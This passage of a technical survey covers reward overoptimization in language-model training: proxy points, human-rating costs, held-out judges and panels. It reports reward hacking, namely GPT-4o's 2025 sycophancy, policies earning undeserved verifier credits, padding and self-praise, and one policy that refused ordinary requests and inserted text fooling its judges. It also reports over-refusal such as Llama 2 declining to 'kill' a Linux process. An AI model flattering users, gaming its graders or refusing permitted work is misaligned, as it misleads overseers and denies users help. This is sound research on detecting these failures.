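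Language models may be able to choose trials more efficiently than standard Bayesian methods. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language model proposed settings for a pretraining run and reached a validation loss of 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while a standard Bayesian method got no lower than 0.9808 in 30 trials. This was a single comparison on a different problem, but needing that many fewer trials would help a great deal when each one takes an eighth of a training run.

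### Later searches over rewards

No later study appears to have used Bayesian, evolutionary or bandit search to set thresholds or caps on reward models. When Dai and colleagues applied constrained PPO to a learned reward model, they went back to full training runs. They ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, compared the reward model's scores with a gold model's, and used the most conservative proxy point they found. Other researchers have searched over reward weights, reward formulas or training settings. How useful their methods are for finding proxy points depends mainly on what the search tries to improve.

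*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the method that Moskovitz and colleagues suggested. Koo and colleagues divide the reward for a response among its tokens, using explanation methods that estimate how much each token contributed to the score. Bayesian optimization chooses the weight of each explanation method. They ran 25 trials of PPO, each on 80 prompts. The first five trials covered the range of weights evenly, and training resumed from the best checkpoint so far. A final PPO run followed the search.

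Tuning the weight on one explanation method, LIME, raised the win rate against the starting model from 54.4% to 57.6% on a helpfulness dataset, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. On a second dataset, it lowered the win rate from 59.2% to 56.7%. Combining LIME with a second method, SHAP, gave 56.3% on the helpfulness data, but adding a third signal reduced this to 51.0%. The search could have given the third signal no weight, so a thorough search should not have done worse with it. Koo and colleagues attribute the drop to using the same 25 trials for a larger search space. A threshold search with many components would run into this problem much sooner.

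Their search also maximizes the average score from the reward model, which is itself the proxy. This is reasonable for deciding how to divide up a reward, but a threshold search with the same goal would push each threshold as high as the policy could reach. Reward score and win rate already diverge in their results, where combining SHAP and LIME gave a higher reward score than LIME alone (6.58 against 6.26) but a lower win rate.

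Two bandit methods have the same limitation. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among a few options and gradually favours those that have worked well. In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2024), the bandit periodically increases the weight on one of three rewards or leaves the weights unchanged. It learns from whether the three rewards then improve on validation data. The method was used to train a small T5 model to write replies that reflect a counselling client's thoughts and feelings. Experts rated the quality of reflection at 32.1 out of 100, compared with 28.3 for equal weights, while fluency was slightly lower (59.4 against 60.3). The experts gave these ratings after training, so the bandit couldn't have used them to detect if one of the rewards had passed its proxy point.

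In *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), a bandit chooses which of several reward models will label each batch of training data. With Llama-3-8B, this raised average accuracy on three reasoning datasets by 2.67 percentage points over combining the reward models' scores. The bandit favours reward models whose labels lead to a low training loss, which means the policy learns to clearly separate preferred responses from rejected ones. But a reward model that always scored longer answers higher would also be easy to learn from, so the accuracy gains show that the method can be useful but don't show that it would detect overoptimization.

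Cheng and colleagues do use an outside measure of quality. A small language model proposes formulas that combine several simple rewards, and reinforcement learning trains it to propose formulas that produce policies with higher success rates on validation tasks. On the MATH benchmark, averaging all the rewards gave 54.9% accuracy, worse than the 59.1% from rewarding correct answers alone. The formula found by the search gave 60.5%, and letting the formula change between rounds gave 60.9%. The difference was larger on household tasks of a kind not seen in training, where the success rate was 76.4% with a changing formula and 65.0% with a fixed one. If the same is true of thresholds, the best pair early in training may not be the best pair later, and a single fixed pair would be a compromise.

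Searches like this are practical because a program can check whether an answer or a task is correct, but they still take many training steps. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) screened 50 candidate reward functions with 500 training steps each, or 25,000 steps in total. Each trial ran for 500 steps because the documentation for the training software recommends at least 300 for a reliable signal. Shorter trials would have used less compute but might have ranked the candidates wrongly, and the cap of one eighth of a run involves the same risk.

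In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) train eight policies in parallel and adjust settings such as the learning rate during training. Their validation sets are small. One has 229 puzzles, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. To avoid reacting to noise, they intervene only when a policy is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than a set margin. They then change its settings at random. If it trails by more than a second, larger margin, they first replace it with a copy of a stronger policy. They also compare policies after equal training time, so that none looks better merely because it has trained for longer.

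On all four benchmarks, this gave better average results than eight independent runs using the same amount of compute. It also kept improving from a poor initial configuration that caused the independent runs to lose their early gains. The settings didn't include reward thresholds, but a developer could give each policy its own thresholds and apply the same rules. Training eight full-length policies would take nearly as much compute as the ten runs used to fit the surface, so this would lose most of the saving expected from a single-run search.

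## Human ratings and developers' reports on helpfulness, factuality and safety rewards

Most of the experiments described so far measured quality with gold models or automatic metrics, but a few studies used human ratings. The most detailed of these date from 2020 and 2022 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They show how human judgments can diverge from a rising reward score, but their numbers don't carry over to current reward models. More recent evidence comes mostly from developers who describe how one kind of reward went wrong.

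### People in the gold model's place

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained policies against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL penalty to see how far they could optimize. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

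The paper shows this only as a curve and doesn't state the score or the KL divergence at the peak. Three of the policies trained against this reward model had divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. A heavily over-optimized one reached 250 nats. Its summaries still conveyed the gist of each post, but nearly all followed the same strange template, with phrases such as "stubbornly postponees" and a closing "pls halp". The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained against a later reward model, stopped at 18 nats, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

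Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. If the model is well calibrated, a summary that scores 1 should therefore beat a typical human-written one about 73% of the time. A developer can compare this prediction with the labellers' choices to find the score at which the model becomes overconfident, which will usually come before quality peaks.

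They also report that labellers rated best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average score as similar in quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting policy. This supports using a score rather than a KL divergence to transfer a threshold from one method to the other. But they don't publish the data for this comparison, and in the gold-model sweeps reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n.

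*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tracked human preferences during training. Crowdworkers chatted with two snapshots of a 52-billion-parameter policy at once and chose the more helpful reply at each turn. The researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings. A one-point difference in reward model score should correspond to about 174 Elo points. The ratings rose substantially over the run but fell well short of what the scores predicted. The paper doesn't report a turning point.

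Much of the shortfall arose because the researchers had calculated the predictions from single replies to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the policy from start to finish. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' own conversations, a significant part of the shortfall disappeared. Anyone looking for a proxy point can avoid mistaking a change of prompts for a failure of the reward model by scoring the same responses that people rate.

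In a cheaper test, the same researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores were close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

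The point where two such scores diverge is not a proxy point. If the training score rises from 1.0 to 2.5 while the other rises from 1.0 to 1.8, the second still indicates that the policy is improving. The researchers caution that the test can also miss a real decline if the two reward models share weaknesses.

To address unreliable high scores, they collected new comparisons from the latest policies roughly every week and retrained the reward model. On held-out data, the final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between the earliest models' responses, but only 67% of those between the newest models' responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead reweights the existing comparisons to resemble the current policy's responses, which requires no new labels.

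### Helpfulness: length and flattery

The survey by Wang and colleagues lists verbosity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the surface features that policies exploit most often. The summarization study measured the effect of length. People edited summaries to improve them, and a separate group compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary longer, both this group and the larger reward model preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the rate fell to 76% for the group and to between 63% and 66% for the reward model.

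Human preferences also depended on length. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the preferred summary from which policy wrote each summary and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero gives an estimate of how often a policy would win at equal length. This adjustment lowered the policies' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. In a sweep, a policy's answers could keep gaining votes because of their length after they have stopped improving in other ways, so it helps to plot the adjusted win rate next to the raw one.

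Flattery is harder to adjust for because it has no simple measure like a word count. The best-known case is an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and started to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an example from *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

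OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. The company's first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

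OpenAI notes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The ratings may work well for removing bad answers but badly for choosing among acceptable ones, because users can give a thumbs-up to an answer that merely agrees with them. A reward component based on them would then have a low proxy point, meaning that it stops tracking true quality at a low score. But OpenAI published no scores, weights or curves, so a simpler explanation also fits: the new component had too much weight from the start, and quality did not improve even early on.

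OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users. The metrics for such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become part of the reward. A policy that learns to win approval by flattery will do well on both the reward and the trial, so the trial was a poor check on the ratings component of the reward. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

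### Factuality: accurate answers to the wrong question

Human preference is also a weak standard for factual accuracy. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. In a small set of test comparisons, the reward model trained on their choices made three confident errors, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Factuality rewards are therefore usually based on checking claims.

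Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a tool called VeriScore, which splits a response into separate claims and checks each one against web search results. If F of a response's T claims are supported, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the response to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance and overall quality. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they first fine-tuned the model on examples and then applied GRPO with different weights. GPT-4o judged the final responses against the starting model's. These are averages over six benchmarks:

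| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

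Training on precision alone made the answers much more accurate but less useful. Adding a reward for detail raised both factual measures further and lowered the win rate again, because the policy padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote one sentence about him and then a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

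Chen and colleagues also warn that a precision reward leads to short, sparse answers, because one correct claim is easier to produce than fifty. In the table, however, the policy trained on precision alone gave more supported claims than the starting model. The +1 in the denominator may have helped, because it gives a single correct claim a reward of only 0.50, compared with 0.91 for ten correct claims and no errors. Supported claims did fall during the fine-tuning stage, from 23.5 to 17.5 per response. In that stage the model learned from whichever of ten sampled responses had the highest precision, but it was also learning a new response format.

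These are final results from separate runs, so we can't tell from them at what precision the win rate began to fall in any run. They do show that precision has no single proxy point. One policy had a precision of 69.7% and won 43.5% of comparisons, while another, which also had a relevance reward, had a precision of 68.1% and won 54.4%. A 68% threshold on precision would be harmless alongside a relevance reward but might be far too high without one. A developer should therefore measure the threshold for a factuality reward with the other components already in place.

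People didn't check any of these results. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the expense, citing an estimate of $4 per response for human fact-checking. They used an 8-billion-parameter judge in the reward but measured win rates with GPT-4o, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting the judge used in training.

### Safety: refusals that no safety rating would penalize

The policies in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gave needless therapy advice because of the data. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then chose the more harmful of two replies. The conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, and the reward model rarely saw a sophisticated answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. It learned what to avoid, but little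 about how to rank acceptable replies. Of about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, only 2,000 involved responses already selected for high scores, and none came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The helpfulness data included 52,000 comparisons of the first kind and 22,000 of the second.

The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also recommended asking crowdworkers for the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. They don't give the harmlessness score at which the policy became over-cautious, and the human ratings they collected during training covered only helpfulness.

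Complaints about over-refusal peaked in 2023. Lambert describes Meta's Llama 2 chat model refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, saying it shouldn't help harm living beings, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 giving a similar answer about Python processes. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method, because developers set the balance between safety and other goals in their data guidelines, and system prompts also contributed. Such refusals have since become less prominent, as developers narrowed the range of requests they treat as harmful and built benchmarks for over-refusal.

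Over-refusal makes a safety reward's proxy point hard to locate. A refusal to explain Linux commands, for example, is safe, so if raters judge only safety, their ratings may never fall, however many harmless questions the policy refuses. Helpfulness does fall, mostly on harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The factuality results are similar, with precision continuing to rise while relevance suffered. To find a peak for either component, the developer has to ask raters to judge the response as a whole, or tell them to mark down needless refusals and irrelevant facts. The choice of instructions will affect where the peak lies.

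### Llama 2's second reward model

*Llama 2* (2023) describes one of the few attempts by a large developer to watch for this kind of divergence throughout a project. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During PPO, a response received its safety score if the prompt was potentially risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. Meta chose the 0.15 threshold to filter out unsafe responses, so it isn't a proxy point. On test data, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, and it caught 55% of all unsafe responses. The rule doesn't limit how high training can push the safety score on risky prompts.

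Meta had three annotators rate a set of answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores were generally well calibrated with these ratings. To guard against Goodhart's law, Meta also scored its policies with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of open preference datasets. It had observed no divergence by the time of publication, which it attributed to updating the reward models with new comparisons over five successive versions of the chat model.

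That explanation is plausible, and the short PPO runs of 200 to 400 iterations, with a KL penalty and early stopping, may have helped too. But the check wasn't fully independent, because Meta's own reward models had also learned partly from open preference datasets. It also can't have been very sensitive to over-refusal, if training contributed to the refusals that Lambert describes. A problem confined to a few oddly worded prompts would barely change a general reward model's scores across a broad mix.

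### What human labels cost

None of these reports gives a numerical proxy point for a helpfulness, factuality or safety reward, and only the summarization study shows human-judged quality rising and then falling. Gao and colleagues say the expense of human labels is a major obstacle to studying the subject, and a short calculation shows how large that expense is.

Suppose a policy wins 55% of comparisons with a fixed reference at one checkpoint and 52% at the next. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this decline, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If people judge the two checkpoints on different prompts, the number of comparisons needed for each is

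n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.55 × 0.45 + 0.52 × 0.48] / (0.55 − 0.52)² ≈ 4,330

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints helps, because some prompts are easy or hard for both. Comparing the two checkpoints directly helps more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 55% and 52% against a common reference imply that the first checkpoint beats the second 53% of the time, so the developer only has to distinguish 53% from 50%. The costs below assume three minutes per comparison and a wage of $20 an hour.

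| Design | Total comparisons | Labeller hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both against a reference, different prompts | 8,700 | 435 | $8,700 |
| Both against a reference, same prompts (correlation of 0.3 between results) | 6,100 | 305 | $6,100 |
| One checkpoint directly against the other | 2,200 | 110 | $2,200 |

Three minutes is a reasonable assumption. The summarization study published about 65,000 comparisons, and its training data took thousands of labeller hours, which is roughly two minutes or more per comparison. Applying the first design to 20 checkpoints would take about 87,000 comparisons, more than the study's whole dataset. Rating three components separately would triple the number of comparisons needed.

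A developer who will accept a less certain answer can collect far fewer comparisons. With 500 for each checkpoint, the better one still comes out ahead 83% of the time. The real difference may also be smaller than 3 points, especially late in training, when all the responses are fairly good. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with one another on 71% of pairs written by a supervised model but on only about 60% of pairs written by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, though the second figure has a standard error of 6 points. Labellers' standards can also drift, so in most batches the researchers included comparisons between the same baseline model and the human-written summaries to detect any change.

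As in the gold-model sweeps, a flat peak is hard to locate even when its height is known. In an invented example, the win rate is 40% at a score of 0 and peaks at 55% at a score of 2:

win rate = 55 − 3.75 × (score − 2)²

With 4,330 comparisons at the peak, the developer knows the win rate there to within about 1.5 percentage points. But every score between 1.1 and 2.9 has a win rate within 3 points of the peak, and the developer can't reliably detect a smaller difference with this many comparisons per checkpoint. The proxy point could be almost anywhere in that range. Near a peak, the loss in quality grows with the square of the distance from it, and the number of comparisons needed to detect a loss is inversely proportional to the square of that loss. Halving the uncertainty about the peak's position therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons.

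Fitting a curve to all the checkpoints is far more efficient. With nine checkpoints spread evenly from 0 to 4 and 500 comparisons at each (4,500 in total), a fitted parabola locates the peak to within about 0.15. Most of this precision comes from the checkpoints far from the peak, so it is worth continuing the run until quality has clearly declined, even though nobody would use the later policies. For a factuality reward, checking 4,500 responses at $4 each would cost $18,000.

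The saving depends on quality following a parabola. If quality fell half as steeply after the peak as it rose before it, the same fit would put the peak at about 2.28 instead of 2, and buying more labels would not correct the error.

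## Held-out judges in place of gold labels

A gold-model sweep tests a reward model trained on the gold model's labels, not the one a developer will use. Having people rate every checkpoint tests the developer's actual reward model but costs thousands of dollars. A held-out judge can test it for less money. The judge is a language model, or a panel of them, that scores the policy's responses at intervals but never supplies reward, so training does not directly push the policy towards the judge's errors. Meta's second reward model for Llama 2 was an early check of this kind.

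### The procedure

1. Choose a judge that is stronger than the training reward model and comes from a different model family. Keep its verdicts out of the reward and out of the reward model's training data.
2. Fix a set of prompts that training doesn't use. Also fix the judge's version and instructions, so that changes in its scores come from the policy.
3. Save checkpoints at regular intervals and have each one respond to the prompts.
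4. Score the same responses with every component reward model and with the judge. If there are several components, ask the judge a separate question about each.
5. Smooth the judge's scores and find their peak. A component's average score at that checkpoint is the estimate of its proxy point.

Testing on new prompts does not remove the need for a separate judge. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose between checkpoints by their win rate on a fixed validation set, but they used the training reward model to decide the wins. This guards against overfitting to the training prompts but not against overoptimizing for that reward model.

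### Two verifiers and one panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed use of this procedure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A model called the verifier marks which of the rubric's criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the held-out panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. A strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of the criteria in each domain.

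The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its score required all three to agree. It graded responses to 300 test prompts per subject using the same rubrics as the verifier, so any gap between the two scores came from how they applied the criteria. For the medical runs, the researchers also used HealthBench, a separate test in which GPT-4.1 graded responses against criteria written by physicians. All scores below are percentages.

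| Step | Panel, medical, weak verifier | Panel, science, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 30.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 35.3 | **29.3** | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | **35.7** | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | **37.9** | 35.5 | 28.5 | **31.9** |
| 400 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
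| 450 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its scores work out to 19%.) Under the strong verifier, the HealthBench score rose until step 350 and then stayed roughly level. The training score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it in every run, so it did not show where quality peaked.

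The peaks are broad. The panel's medical scores at steps 250 and 350 differ by 0.03 points, and its science scores are almost flat from step 200. A developer could reasonably place the medical peak anywhere from step 200 to step 350, and the range of training scores across those steps would be the uncertainty in the threshold. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the table doesn't show how much the peak would move with another random seed.

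To find out how much of the training score was undeserved, they defined an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums cover every criterion of every prompt. The criterion's weight is w, N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

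Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise in medicine. Under the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The exploitation rate can also rise when the policy is not exploiting anything new. Suppose a policy's responses fail 700 criteria and the verifier wrongly credits a random 10% of them at each checkpoint. About 63 of these 70 wrong credits will be new each time. If the policy also learns to meet 100 more criteria between two early checkpoints, the rate is 63/163, or 39%. If it later learns only 30 between checkpoints, the rate is 63/93, or 68%, although the verifier makes no more mistakes than before. Random errors can't be the whole explanation in these runs, because the training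 score kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. Still, no particular value of the exploitation rate marks the proxy point, so the rate is better for diagnosing a run than for setting a threshold.

The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. The verifier credited a criterion with several parts when the response satisfied only some of them (36%), accepted content that the response implied but never stated (35%), or accepted something merely related to what the criterion required (29%). The strong verifier gave about a seventh as many undeserved credits, in nearly the same proportions.

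### Declines that come late or not at all

*Rubric Dropout* followed a similar design, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. The judge cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which was affordable only because it graded responses once every 20 steps instead of grading every training response. In medicine, the held-out score peaked near step 240 and then declined mildly compared with science, where it had fallen 22 points from its peak by step 600.

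The researchers point out that a fixed bias can't make the held-out score fall while the training judge's score rises. If the held-out judge scores every checkpoint 5 points too high, its whole curve moves up and the peak stays where it is. They therefore interpret changes in the gap between the two judges' scores but never its size. A bias that grows or shrinks as the policy changes can move the peak, and they acknowledge that their test can't rule this out.

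The method that gives the paper its name removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, removing the same ones for every response to a prompt, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, removing half the criteria hardly changed the medical peak (31.5% against 31.2%) and raised the science peak from 67.5% to 69.8%. The benefit was larger late in training, between steps 400 and 600, when the held-out score averaged 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science and 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine. A threshold set somewhat too high would therefore do less damage with this method, although each condition had only one run.

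The length of run needed to see a decline depends on the bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which the researchers choose the bias. The training reward is an ordinary judge's score, plus a 0.5 bonus when a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a particular format or praise of the response itself. The researchers also record the score without the bonus, so they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving.

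They tried the four features on two datasets with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. They date the onset to the step at which both the gap between the two rewards and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses passed set levels. The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. The policy tended to find a bias sooner when the feature occurred more often in good responses than in bad ones early in training. The policy never exploited the bias in the other two settings, possibly because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

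A 400-step sweep would have missed two of the six onsets and suggested that the reward was safe to maximize. If the judge's curve is still rising at the end of a run, the developer knows only that any peak lies beyond the scores reached so far.

### When the judge and the reward share a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong verifier's medical run looked healthy only as long as the judges used the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without it, they preferred the starting model's response on 78.4%. They also rated both policies from 1 to 7:

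| Aspect | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the difference. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. A panel that applies the same rubric will not penalize what the rubric leaves out, even if it checks each criterion accurately.

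The result without the rubric also depends on instructions. The judges' prompt emphasized factual correctness and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate response. These rules are sensible, but they penalize the kind of response that training had produced. No human raters compared the two policies, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Even so, the developer should not give the held-out judge the training rubric as its only guide, and should decide what counts as quality before looking at the curves.

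Asking about each aspect separately also shows which component needs a lower threshold. Completeness stayed above the starting model's level in all four main runs, while factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety fell below it.

### How much a panel adds

A panel is more reliable than one judge only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority served as the correct answer. To express how much independent information the panel contains, Kohli uses

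effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391 on the main dataset, nine judges count as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more can never raise the total above about 2.6. By the same formula, a panel of three counts as 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

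The main tasks were short classification problems with many items that people disagree on, so the exact figures may not apply to grading long answers. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on a benchmark of paired responses, which is closer to what a held-out judge does.

This weakens the case for treating unanimous rejection by Mahmoud and colleagues' panel as proof that a credit was undeserved. They compared every model with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using a measure of agreement that counts passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The strong training verifier scored within that range, at 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the expert labels give little reason to assume that the panel was right when it rejected one of that verifier's credits. The panel's rejections of the weak verifier's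 credits are better supported, because that verifier scored only 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. In both subjects, the responses came from GPT-4 models and not from the trained policies, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

Judges can also favour answers from models in their own family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes this bias as overconfidence and corrects it by adjusting the judge's probabilities for particular groups of answers. A constant family bonus wouldn't move the peak, and in the gold-model sweeps the bonus barely changed under best-of-n. It could move the peak if training made the policy's style more like that of the judge's family. The policy will absorb the reward model's preferences, which is a good reason to choose a judge from a different family than the reward model.

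Adding a second judge doesn't always help. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained with the plain average of two judges' scores as its reward did worse on HealthBench than one trained with the better judge alone (30.7% against 33.8%). A judge whose scores are included in the reward is also no longer held out.

### Policies that fool the held-out judge

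Shared weaknesses are most serious when a policy finds one. Gupta and Joshi's survey of errors in automated rewards, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), mentions a policy that fooled its judge and reached an 89.6% win rate in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark. Liu, Yu and colleagues reported the result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

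In one study, GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on its scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, and others reasoned in writing first. When policies trained against the score-only judges, the gold judge's score rose and then fell, as the procedure requires. When policies trained against the best reasoning judges, the gold judge's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

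The researchers read the responses of a Llama-3.1-8B policy from one of these runs. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that misled the judge into rating the refusal highly. The gold judge's instructions already warned against such tricks, and making the warnings more specific didn't help. GPT-4.1, which played no part in training, gave this policy its 89.6% win rate over Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the benchmark's set of hard prompts, the policy won only 39.1%, while another policy trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs won 86.2%.

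A developer relying on either judge would have placed the proxy point at the end of training, where the responses were useless. The training judge's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a score-only judge that used rubrics reached 89.7 and a reasoning judge reached 89.3. The gold judge detected the decline in policies trained on the score-only judge, but it gave high scores to poor responses from policies trained on the reasoning judge.

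The best reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, while policies trained against reasoning judges that lacked this training did not fool the gold judge. By imitating the gold judge so closely, the best judges may have picked up its weaknesses, which the policy could then find without being scored by the gold judge. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have done better.

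In CHERRL, an outside judge missed a milder problem, a policy that had learned to praise its own answers. That policy scored 23.7% on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the bias. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as judge (10.5% against 8.5%).

Reading responses is an easy safeguard. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 of the Llama policy's responses and found the same trick throughout, so reading a handful would have been enough to notice it. Subtler faults need a more systematic check.

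### Correcting the judge with human labels

People can rate a small random sample of the responses at each checkpoint, and the developer can use their ratings to estimate and subtract the judge's average error. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference (PPI). In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives for language-model judges, the estimate is

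corrected average = (judge's average on n responses) − (1/m) Σ (judge's score − human score)

where the sum runs over m separate responses that both the judge and people have scored. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that both samples come from the same policy and the human scores are right. Its variance is

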